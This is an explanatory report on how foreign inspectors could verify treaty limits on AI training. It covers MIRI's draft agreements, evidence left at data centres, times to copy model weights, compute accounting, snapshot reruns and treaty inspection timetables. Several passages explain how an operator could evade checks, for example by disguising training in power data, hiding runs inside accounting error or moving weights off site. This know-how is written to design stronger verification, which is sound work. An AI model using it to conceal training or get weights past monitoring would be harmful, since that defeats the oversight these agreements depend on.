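# Getting Inspectors into AI Training Sites Quickly: Access Rights, Voting Rules and Disputes under International Agreements

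## What inspections of AI training sites would be for

An inspection of an AI training site is a visit by foreign or international officials to a data centre to check whether its operators are keeping to an agreed limit on training AI models. No such limit is in force, but researchers have drafted agreements that would impose one, and the American and Chinese governments now discuss the risks of AI at the highest level. So the access rules that a limit would need are now a practical subject. Most of the precedents come from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Those treaties were designed for reactors, missiles and factories, and a data centre differs importantly from these in that its product is information.

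### Training runs, weights and sites

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that turns input into output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, sometimes trillions, and no programmer chooses their values. Developers start with random weights, run examples through the network, measure how far its output is from what they want, and have the computer adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. This repeats an enormous number of times, until the weights make the model useful. The whole computation is called a training run. Developers usually follow it with shorter runs, called post-training, which adjust the weights so that the model follows instructions or does better at some kind of task.

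A training run produces a model's weights, which developers store as ordinary computer files. Anyone with the files and enough chips can use the model or train it further without repeating the original run. A training site is a data centre where training runs take place, including its specialised AI chips, the storage that holds the data and weights, and the network links that connect the chips to one another and the building to the outside world.

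### Why rivals would want a limit checked

People want limits on AI training for different reasons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, give the most drastic reason in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think that developers are not on track to control artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and that losing control of one would plausibly cause human extinction. They therefore want governments to halt progress towards it, for decades if necessary. They also list reasons that a less worried government might accept, including biological weapons, mass unemployment, and the danger that one power attacks another to stop its AI project.

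Whatever the reason for an agreement, enforcing it raises the same problem. Suppose the United States and China both promise to train nothing above a certain size. Both are better off if they keep the promise, but either would be in serious trouble if it stopped while the other continued in secret. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause alone would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without control over other countries would last perhaps a couple of years. With leads that short, a secret run is tempting and a promise alone gives little assurance. Each government would want evidence of whether the other was complying. It would also want a way to prove its own compliance, because a rival that cannot verify it may well assume cheating and start training again.

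Frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips, and intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. From a satellite, a data centre using an old model to answer users' questions (inference) can look much like one training a forbidden new model.

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem. In early 1963, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many on-site inspections each side would accept in a year under a comprehensive test ban. Washington wanted seven, and Moscow would accept no more than three. The Americans wanted inspectors on the ground because seismometers could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Because the two sides never agreed on inspections, the treaty they signed that summer banned tests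 in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

Inspections also have drawbacks, even for a state that complies. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, and that their agreement as a whole would mean giving up the American lead in AI and burdening industry and financial markets.

### Two drafts from MIRI

MIRI has published two draft agreements detailed enough to test. The earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, came out in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would be open to every state and would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member governing council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats by right, and the other ten would go to elected states from different regions. A technical secretariat under a director-general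 would do the daily work. This structure comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the ban on chemical weapons, and the voting procedures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The drafters admit that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses.

The November 2025 draft accompanies the report by Scher and colleagues. Its council starts with only the United States and China. Other states join the agreement without council seats but could gain them later. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council reflects who actually holds power over AI and can change the rules quickly. But most of the world would live under rules that two governments control. The two members must also agree on decisions, while the council of 15 decides by majority vote.

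The commentary on the September draft had already compared a central agency with a bilateral arrangement. A central agency needs more trust between states, some of which would doubt its independence from its strongest members, while a bilateral arrangement requires each side to give up less autonomy.

The two drafts use the same figures for the size of training runs, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

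| Size of the run | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report to the agency, which may monitor, pause or refuse the run | Advance approval, then monitoring |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | Ban |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Ban |

The middle row of the September draft is slightly inconsistent. Its commentary describes a duty to report that doesn't require approval, but the article lets the agency deny a run if it gets too little access to the data, and treats 30 days of silence from the agency as approval.

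These limits are low. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the level at which the ban starts. MIRI's *Summary* of the November draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The weights of many such models are already public and cannot be recalled, so the drafters settled for a separate post-training rule that forbids large modifications.

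FLOP is also only a proxy for a model's abilities. The drafters would rather limit those abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training. Because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation every year, both drafts let the director-general change the thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days before the council has to approve.

The drafts use the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second, as their reference chip. Sixteen H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, are the largest cluster that either draft leaves unmonitored. At full speed, such a cluster needs about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in 28 hours at full speed, or in a little over two days at half speed, the rate Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training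 costs.

A forbidden training run could be finished before anyone outside suspected it. Inspectors enforcing a FLOP limit would often have to establish what a set of chips did last week, whereas inspectors who count missiles can look at the missiles themselves. A past training run leaves behind only its records and the trained model.

### Four kinds of inspection

Both drafts would gather all clusters above the 16-chip line into facilities that the authorities know about and can monitor. There are four main ways to check sites. In a routine inspection, inspectors regularly visit a site that the host state has declared and compare what they find with the declaration. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another state's request. Resident inspectors stay at a site permanently and follow its daily work. Remote monitoring uses cameras, seals and sensors instead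 of people and sends their readings to an inspectorate elsewhere.

All four have precedents in arms control. American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with cameras and sensors running around the clock at a growing number of them. The challenge inspection comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The nearest model for resident inspectors is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed each side to watch the perimeter of a missile plant on the other's territory.

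Under the November draft, as MIRI describes it, a training run between the two thresholds would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The technical body could then ask for copies of the model at set points during the run, and any member state could request a challenge inspection.

The combination is necessary because three of the four kinds of inspection work only at sites the host state has declared. Cameras and resident staff can make cheating at a declared site very hard, but they do nothing about smuggled chips in an undeclared warehouse. An inspectorate can address those only through a challenge inspection, the kind that a host state has most reason to resist and that depends most on speed.

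### What governments had agreed by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no published international agreement gives foreign inspectors the right to enter an AI training site.

The current American-Chinese talks go back to May 2026, when the two countries' leaders met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Washington's aims for the dialogue fell well short of inspection. American officials suggested that leading laboratories in both countries share safety data and "police themselves", according to a Reuters report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *US And China Reportedly Prepare For High-Stakes AI Safety Dialogue*.

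In late September Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with a further AI dialogue due in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026), but Trump and his officials use that term for AI in general. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). An incident channel lets one government ask another what is happening, but it does not oblige either to admit inspectors.

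Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Four days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Neither the reported statements from the meeting nor Guterres's call dealt with entry to data centres.

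Experts outside government have gone further, though mostly on matters other than inspections. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes proposals published in September by an American and a Chinese scholar from a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua. They call for red lines around nuclear command systems, human control over serious cyberattacks, and a military hotline for AI incidents. None of these involves inspecting a data centre, and neither government has publicly endorsed them. Baptista and Chen also quote Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials will not respond until the top leadership has agreed a position, which can take days. If she is right, a Chinese decision on admitting inspectors could be just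 as slow.

The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November. The paper, by Chinese and Western authors, examines how governments could turn broad aims into claims that someone can check. It sorts the methods of checking into those based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. It describes the methods as uneven in maturity and calls for more research and testing before governments settle on any.

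Others think that even talk of limits is premature. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* disagrees with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the US-China dialogue to aim for constraints on both countries' AI. It objects that this would treat the dialogue like an arms control negotiation, and argues that even a mechanism for managing crises, with agreed red lines, is more than the next phase can deliver.

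MIRI's plan for reaching an agreement starts with a joint pledge not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The second stage adds secure communication channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. Verifiable limits and joint tests of verification come only after that. The September incident channel belongs, at best, to the second stage.

The one sign of movement on physical access concerns nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials have talked informally about visiting each other's nuclear facilities, an idea the Chinese side raised first, according to a CNN report summarised in Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites*. They have no agreement yet, but visits would give both governments some practice in letting the other side in.

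A nuclear inspector who arrives a few days late will still find most of what was there, because nobody can empty a weapons laboratory or an enrichment plant in an afternoon. At an AI training site, the most important evidence would be a file containing the trained model's weights. The weights can be sent off site over a network or deleted within minutes, so it is unclear whether a right of entry can work for AI.

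## What evidence a training site holds and how quickly it can disappear

Even if the weights are gone when inspectors arrive, a large training run leaves traces in the site's logs, its electricity use, the memories of its staff and the files of other companies. Some of these traces last for years, and the operator (the company or agency that runs the site) does not control several of them.

### What inspectors could look for

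Developers save more than the finished weights. During a run, the software regularly saves a snapshot of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that developers don't lose weeks of work in a crash. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six openly published models, contains an unusually full inventory of what is left at the end. For the largest model, which has 375 billion weights, the developers kept 758 gigabytes of final weights, 68 snapshots and the logs of eight training runs. The training data for the whole family come to 21.6 terabytes. Inspectors who found such a collection intact could reconstruct much of a model's history. However, the operator controls every file and may have innocent reasons to delete snapshots, such as freeing storage. The 68 snapshots would fill about 52 terabytes if each were as large as the final weights.

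A site's logs record which jobs ran on which chips, and which files the storage system wrote, copied or removed. They are small and cheap to keep, but the operator usually decides how long to keep them and can also alter them. A small working prototype, *AIBoMGen* (2026), signs training records and takes digital fingerprints of them so that later tampering can be detected. So far it handles only simple models for tables and images. Records of how customers used a model are even less complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some AI companies promise customers they will retain nothing, so a gap in those records is not suspicious by itself.

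The chips are the hardest thing to remove, since emptying a hall of 10,000 of them takes people, vehicles and days of work. But as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) stresses, they show only what a site could have run, not what it did run. The cabling is more informative, because a large training run needs fast links among thousands of chips, whereas small groups of chips can answer users' questions with little traffic between groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else, which could serve users efficiently but could not usefully join a large run. Staff can rewire a hall faster than they can empty it, so inspectors would want to see the cabling early.

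Electricity use is harder to fake. In training, the chips compute together and then exchange results together, about once a second, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector caught at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tested eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, that disguise also raised the computation needed by 93% to 267%.

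These are good results, but the power data came from a mathematical model of a data centre, not a real one. Other equipment with a similar cycle also triggers the detector. The detector also needs a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second. A billing meter that stores one reading every 15 minutes can show that a site was busy, but not what it was doing. Power records can last for years, but the useful kind exists only if somebody installed the right meter before the run began. Cooling records are cruder, though inspectors could use them to check whether the power figures are plausible.

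Staff memories are evidence that an operator cannot delete. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. But a government could confine a forbidden project to a small, loyal and closely watched team, and as AI does more of the engineering, fewer people need to know about it. Baker and colleagues call the reliability of testimony unclear, but testimony needs less preparation than any technical method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes whistleblowers and search warrants among 28 ways to check on AI research, some of which are not yet ready for use.

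The last kind of evidence is other organisations' records. Utilities know how much electricity they sold, chip suppliers know what they shipped, and cloud customers know what computing time they rented and when. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. An invoice shows that chips arrived but not what they computed. A host state can also pressure its own utilities and companies, so foreign suppliers' records are probably more reliable.

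The lifetimes in this table are rough estimates.

| Evidence | What it can show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and snapshots | The model and the stages of its training | Minutes, if the operator wants them gone |
| Job and storage logs | Which chips ran which jobs, and which files moved | Minutes, unless someone outside holds a copy or fingerprint |
| Chips and cabling | What the site could have run | Days or weeks for chips, perhaps hours for cabling |
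| Power and cooling records | When the site was busy, and possibly whether it was training | Years, if someone outside the site keeps them |
| Staff testimony | What people did and what their managers told them | Years, though witnesses can leave, refuse or lie |
| Records of utilities, suppliers and customers | Deliveries, consumption and rented computing time | Years, under those organisations' own rules |

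### How long it takes to copy a model

The time needed to send a model over a network depends on three numbers:

transfer time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a file of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. It takes 80 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes that speed as typical for a single link at the edge of a data centre, and a large site has several.

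One trillion parameters is a realistic model size. According to *JFinBench* (2026), a test of AI models on Japanese financial exams, several models with public weights have about that many, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. K2-Horizon's files use about two bytes per parameter, so its largest model takes up more space than the one-byte rule would give.

| Files to send | At 100 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
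|---|---|---|---|
| Largest K2-Horizon model, 758 gigabytes | 61 seconds | 1.7 hours | 70 days |
| One trillion parameters at one byte, 1 terabyte | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte, 2.8 terabytes | 3.7 minutes | 6.2 hours | 259 days |

These figures assume that nothing else is using the link and that the storage at both ends can keep up. But a site that reached only a tenth of the full speed would still send a terabyte in about 13 minutes. Sending all 68 K2-Horizon snapshots over one link at full speed would take about 70 minutes. The megabit column matters because an agreement could limit link speeds to around that level before any inspection.

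A limit on the network would not stop someone from carrying the weights out. A terabyte fits on one ordinary storage drive, and Baker and colleagues mention a 2-terabyte drive that sold for $90 in 2024.

### Whether a prohibited run took place

Inspectors at a suspected site may have to answer three questions: whether a prohibited run took place, where the weights are now, and whether other copies exist. Deleting the weights hinders the first question least, because inspectors can still account for how the site's chips were used. Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite and countable, so the more of it inspectors can match to permitted work, the less remains for anything else.

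Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In the simplest version, inspectors count the hours for which the chips were active and then estimate how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The method's weak point is utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches. Suppose an operator declares a run of 10²³ FLOP on H100 chips, each of which can perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour at peak. If the inspectors assume 50% utilisation, the run accounts for about 56,000 chip-hours. If the operator's engineers managed only 40%, the chips were busy for about 70,000, and an honest operator has 14,000 chip-hours it can't explain. If the inspectors assume a lower figure to be fair, a dishonest operator with better engineers can hide undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues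 suggest assuming a high figure and giving operators technical help to reach it.

Small accounting errors could hide a training run that exceeds the thresholds in MIRI's drafts. Ten thousand H100s supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 are enough for about 6 × 10²³ FLOP at half speed, six times the level above which the drafts ban post-training. Baker and colleagues don't promise enough precision to detect a run that small. Their methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and 5,000 H100s at half speed perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, twenty times the drafts' upper limit. Accounting could therefore expose a very large secret run at a known site, but a run just over the drafts' limit might go undetected.

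### Checking a run against its declaration

Accounting is useful only if the declared work is real, so inspectors also need a way to check a declared run afterwards. The leading idea is to combine saved snapshots, hashes and reruns.

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A common version is 32 bytes long, whether the file holds a kilobyte or a terabyte. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run that used hashes to keep computers around the world synchronized. Each computer downloaded the latest snapshot, computed its hash, and discarded the snapshot if the hash didn't match the one the training computers had published.

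Under an international agreement, the procedure would work roughly as follows. The operator saves a snapshot at agreed points during the run and immediately gives the inspectorate its hash, which reveals nothing about the weights but commits the operator to exact files. Months later, inspectors choose two neighbouring snapshots at random and request them, along with the code and data the operator declared for the training between them. They check the files against the hashes. Then, on computers that both sides trust, they repeat the declared training from the earlier snapshot and check whether the result is close to the later one. If the operator says the files are gone, the inspectorate still has the hashes of files that the operator was supposed to keep.

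Reruns are more likely to catch extensive falsification than minor falsification. A run with 68 snapshots in sequence has 67 stretches between them. If the operator falsified half of those stretches, rerunning five at random would expose it about 97% of the time. If it falsified only one, the chance would be about 7%, and the five reruns would repeat about 7% of the original computation. Baker and colleagues therefore also want every stretch to undergo tests that need little computation. For example, inspectors could check that the starting weights and the order of the training data were random, and that each snapshot shows signs of having memorised the data it saw most recently. Nobody has yet shown that these tests would catch every false history. Rerunning an honest stretch can also give slightly different results, because chips round numbers in ways that depend on the hardware and the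 order of operations.

Researchers described this idea in 2021 as "proof of learning", and a 2023 proposal by Shavit applied it to rules on large training runs. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart, both of MIRI, estimated that logging snapshots or their hashes was one to five years away. They called the mutually trusted computing facility that reruns require "a tall order" and thought most other verification methods also needed years of research.

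Two of those years have passed, and reruns are still not ready. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods, including reruns, until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. In 2026 Cankaya and colleagues still listed exact replay of past computations as a challenge. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements and found that seven would put inspectors on site, but only three provide for rerunning declared work. They are more optimistic than the others about known sites, mainly because inspectors who cannot verify what the chips are doing can insist on switching them off. Switching off the chips would prevent future runs but would not help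 inspectors establish what the site had already done.

Physical inspection needs no new technology. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could deploy it now, but audits at the highest level of assurance, which are designed to detect active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could count a site's chips and interview its staff next month, but they could not yet carry out a rerun that both governments would accept as conclusive.

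Even a perfect rerun would prove that the declared run was genuine but could not rule out an undeclared one, so inspectors need both reruns and compute accounting.

### Where the weights are now

If the evidence points to a prohibited run, inspectors who find a file of weights, at the site or elsewhere, have a reasonable chance of recognising it. An exact copy of a logged snapshot has the same hash. Further training or compression changes the hash, but other traces may survive. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), researchers have reconstructed the family trees of models from their weights alone, so inspectors might be able to show that a file descends from a forbidden model. Watermarks, which are deliberate marks in a model's output or weights, are less dependable because common modifications often make them undetectable.

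The hard part is knowing where to look. If the weights left over the network, the best lead is a record of outgoing traffic. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that hashes and timestamps everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the original data, and inspectors can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance.

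That is about the right sensitivity, because a link running at 100 gigabits per second carries about 1,080 terabytes a day, and a 1-terabyte model is roughly a thousandth of that. Recording the traffic would also burden the operator, who would have to store all of it for as long as the agreement required.

Cankaya and colleagues have published a design that they think a small team could turn into a demonstration device in a few months. It would cover only the wires it is attached to, so someone would still have to watch the building for hidden links and for drives carried out in people's pockets. Without a record of this kind from before the inspection, inspectors would have to depend on storage logs, witnesses and intelligence agencies, and might never find out where the weights went.

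### Whether other copies exist

A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Proving that it lacks one is much harder, as Harack and colleagues note, because the other side can always suspect that something is hidden. Inspectors can partly get around this for computing power by counting chips and hours, but they cannot count copies of a file in the same way because there is no fixed number of them.

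Inspectors may be able to confirm that another copy of a model exists, by finding it themselves or through a witness, but they can't confirm that none does. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once other states know a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. Ordinary training makes the problem worse because it produces many copies along the way. Deleting the weights in front of inspectors shows only that one copy is gone, so even an honest state has no way to clear itself.

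Barnett, who also works at MIRI, concludes that governments should prevent dangerous models from being trained rather than count on containing them afterwards. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If an agreement failed to stop the training, governments would then have to monitor very small clusters all over the world.

Baker and colleagues leave open the alternative of controlling the weights from the beginning. If the weights existed only in encrypted form, and only chips with special security features could decrypt them, inspectors might be able to verify that they knew of every use of the model. But independent researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of chips from leading companies, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips would withstand attacks by a state. For a model that already exists without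 such protection, an inspectorate could report the copies it had found but could not certify that there were no others.

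## How long it takes inspectors to reach a site

The useful measure of an inspectorate's speed is the time from the first credible suspicion to an inspector entering the building. First, a state or the inspectorate itself files a request, and somebody decides whether to grant it. The inspectorate then notifies the host state, and the team travels to a point of entry, which is an airport or border crossing that the host state has designated for inspectors. The two sides settle the boundary of the site, and the host state lets the team in. Some of these stages can overlap. For example, the team can travel during the notice period.

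Treaties limit these stages with notice periods, which set the earliest that inspectors may arrive, and deadlines, which set the longest that the host state may keep them waiting. Access can still be slow under an agreement with very short notice if its deadlines are long.

None of the existing treaties limits the time between suspecting a violation and requesting an inspection, and an intelligence agency could spend weeks gathering enough evidence for a request.

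### The treaty timetables

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed timetable for visits to suspected sites. According to the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a state that wants a challenge inspection sends its request to the convention's executive council and its director-general, who has one hour to acknowledge it. The requesting state can withhold the exact location at first, but must supply it in time for the director-general to tell the host state at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival. The host state receives the request at the same time, so it may have only 12 hours' warning.

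Most of the delay can come after the inspectors land, while the two sides argue about the boundary of the area to be inspected. The requesting state proposes this boundary on a map. It must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through existing security fences. If the host state accepts the proposal, it has 36 hours from the inspectors' arrival to bring them to the boundary.

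If the host state refuses the perimeter the inspectors requested, it has 24 hours from their arrival to propose its own. The new perimeter must enclose everything inside the original one, so the host state cannot use it to exclude a building. The two sides may negotiate at the point of entry until hour 24. If they still disagree, the host state must take the team to the wider perimeter by hour 36, where they may negotiate for another 72 hours. At hour 108, four and a half days after arrival, the wider perimeter becomes final. By then the host state must have given the inspectors access to the area they originally requested. Including the 12 hours' notice before arrival, a host state can keep inspectors out of that area for five days without missing a deadline.

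Inspectors reach a site faster if the host state has already declared it, because the declaration fixes the site's boundary. The team must reach that boundary within 24 hours of arrival, and for most declared sites the briefing before entry can last up to three hours.

While chemical inspectors wait outside a site, they may take air, soil and effluent samples in a 50-metre band around either perimeter, starting as soon as they reach it. Inspectors waiting outside a data centre would learn much less, because computation leaves no residue in the soil. The perimeter could also miss the weights, which may be stored in another city and connected by fibre. The requesting state would have to know about that building to ask for it. No state has yet requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so nobody knows how the timetable would work in practice.

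The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, is slower. Article IV, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), requires the director-general to pass an inspection request to the host state within six hours. The host state then has 72 hours to provide an explanation, and the executive council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. The team must land within six days of the request, after at least 24 hours' formal notice. The treaty's protocol, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), gives the host state 36 hours to take the team to the inspection area and requires work to begin within 72 hours of arrival. On the slowest permitted schedule, inspectors start work nine days after the request, and the host state has known about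 it for almost all of that time.

A nine-day delay is tolerable after a nuclear explosion because the explosion leaves physical traces underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, and for another 70 with its council's consent. Nobody has used this timetable because the treaty has not entered into force (CTBTO, *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*).

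The IAEA uses shorter notice periods under the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement that 141 states had in force in March 2023, according to the IAEA (2023). The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting any location it specifies outside a declared site, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for a routine inspection or to check its design, they can ask to see any other place on that site with as little as two hours' notice, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). Two hours is enough because the inspectors have already travelled and the host state has already let them in.

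American and Soviet negotiators found another way to shorten the warning. Under the 1987 INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming to the country. It named the site only after the team had landed, between 4 and 24 hours later, and the host then had nine hours to get the team there. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons, kept late naming but lengthened the notice to 32 hours. Both treaties have since ended, and both covered only sites that the two sides had listed in advance. Late naming would help less with AI, because an operator with forbidden training runs at several sites could pause all of them as soon as it heard a team was on its way, although that would cost it more than pausing one.

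The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would require the host state to grant access within 24 hours of the governing council calling for a challenge inspection. The team would have to travel within that time, and a direct flight between Washington and Beijing takes around 14 hours, so it would need to leave almost at once. However, the article on challenge inspections sets no deadline for the council's decision, so the whole process could take much longer than a day. A state that first asked for an explanation under the draft's separate article on disputes might wait five days for an answer. Scher and colleagues halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for such answers, and they think even five may be too long.

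| Agreement | Decision on the request | Notice to the host state | Latest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, undeclared site | During the notice period | At least 12 hours before arrival | 108 hours after arrival |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, most declared sites | During the notice period | At least 12 hours before arrival | About 27 hours after arrival |
| Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | Within 96 hours | At least 24 hours before arrival | 72 hours after arrival, nine days after the request |
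| IAEA Additional Protocol | By the agency itself | At least 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already on site | When the notice ends |
| INF treaty (ended 2019) | None needed | At least 16 hours before arrival | 33 hours after arrival |
| MIRI's November draft | No deadline | None specified | 24 hours after the council's call |

### Two delays in Syria

The deadlines assume that the host state cooperates and that inspectors can reach the site safely. Neither was true for investigators of alleged chemical weapons attacks in Syria. They were not carrying out challenge inspections, but their journeys are some of the best evidence of how long entry takes when a government is reluctant.

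In August 2013, United Nations inspectors took five days to reach the site of a sarin attack in Ghouta, a belt of suburbs around Damascus, although they were already in the city with their equipment, a few kilometres away. They had arrived three days before the attack to investigate other allegations. The attack took place on 21 August, and the American government estimated that it killed more than 1,400 people. The Syrian government agreed to a visit on 25 August, and the inspectors entered the area the next day, when snipers fired on one of their cars.

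Inspectors first visited Douma, also near Damascus, two weeks after the attack there on 7 April 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a fact-finding team on 12 April, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Explosives, other security risks and a hostile crowd that confronted a reconnaissance party kept the team out of Douma until 21 April, almost a week after it reached Syria.

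Both teams still reached findings. Sarin is persistent, and Greengarden recounts that a forensic team found traces of it in an Iraqi Kurdish village more than four years after an air raid. Chlorine, the suspected agent at Douma, disperses much faster, but investigators there could also examine buildings and interview casualties and witnesses. Their final report concluded that the attackers had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine.

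Inspectors would not face snipers at a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou, so the Syrian cases probably exaggerate the delay that danger would cause. But some delays occurred without fighting at the site. In January 2017 the OPCW gave Syria ten days' notice of an inspection at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Two days before the team was due to leave, the government asked for a postponement on security grounds, and the inspectors did not get in until 25 February, more than five weeks after the notice. They found nothing suspicious, but Greengarden points out that the government could have moved or hidden chlorine cylinders in the meantime.

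### How long a training run takes

How fast inspectors need to be depends partly on how long a forbidden training run lasts:

run time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

A reasonable estimate of an H100's useful speed is 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak. Scher and colleagues assume half of peak, so the runs below take slightly longer than they would under that assumption. Newer chips are faster and would shorten all the times in the table.

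| Size of the run | On 10,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, where the drafts ban post-training | 6.9 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, where the drafts ban all training | 2.9 days | 6.9 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days |

A strong model can be trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues note that many near-frontier models of 2025 took only slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. A run of that size would take about 35 hours on 100,000 H100s and about two weeks on 10,000.

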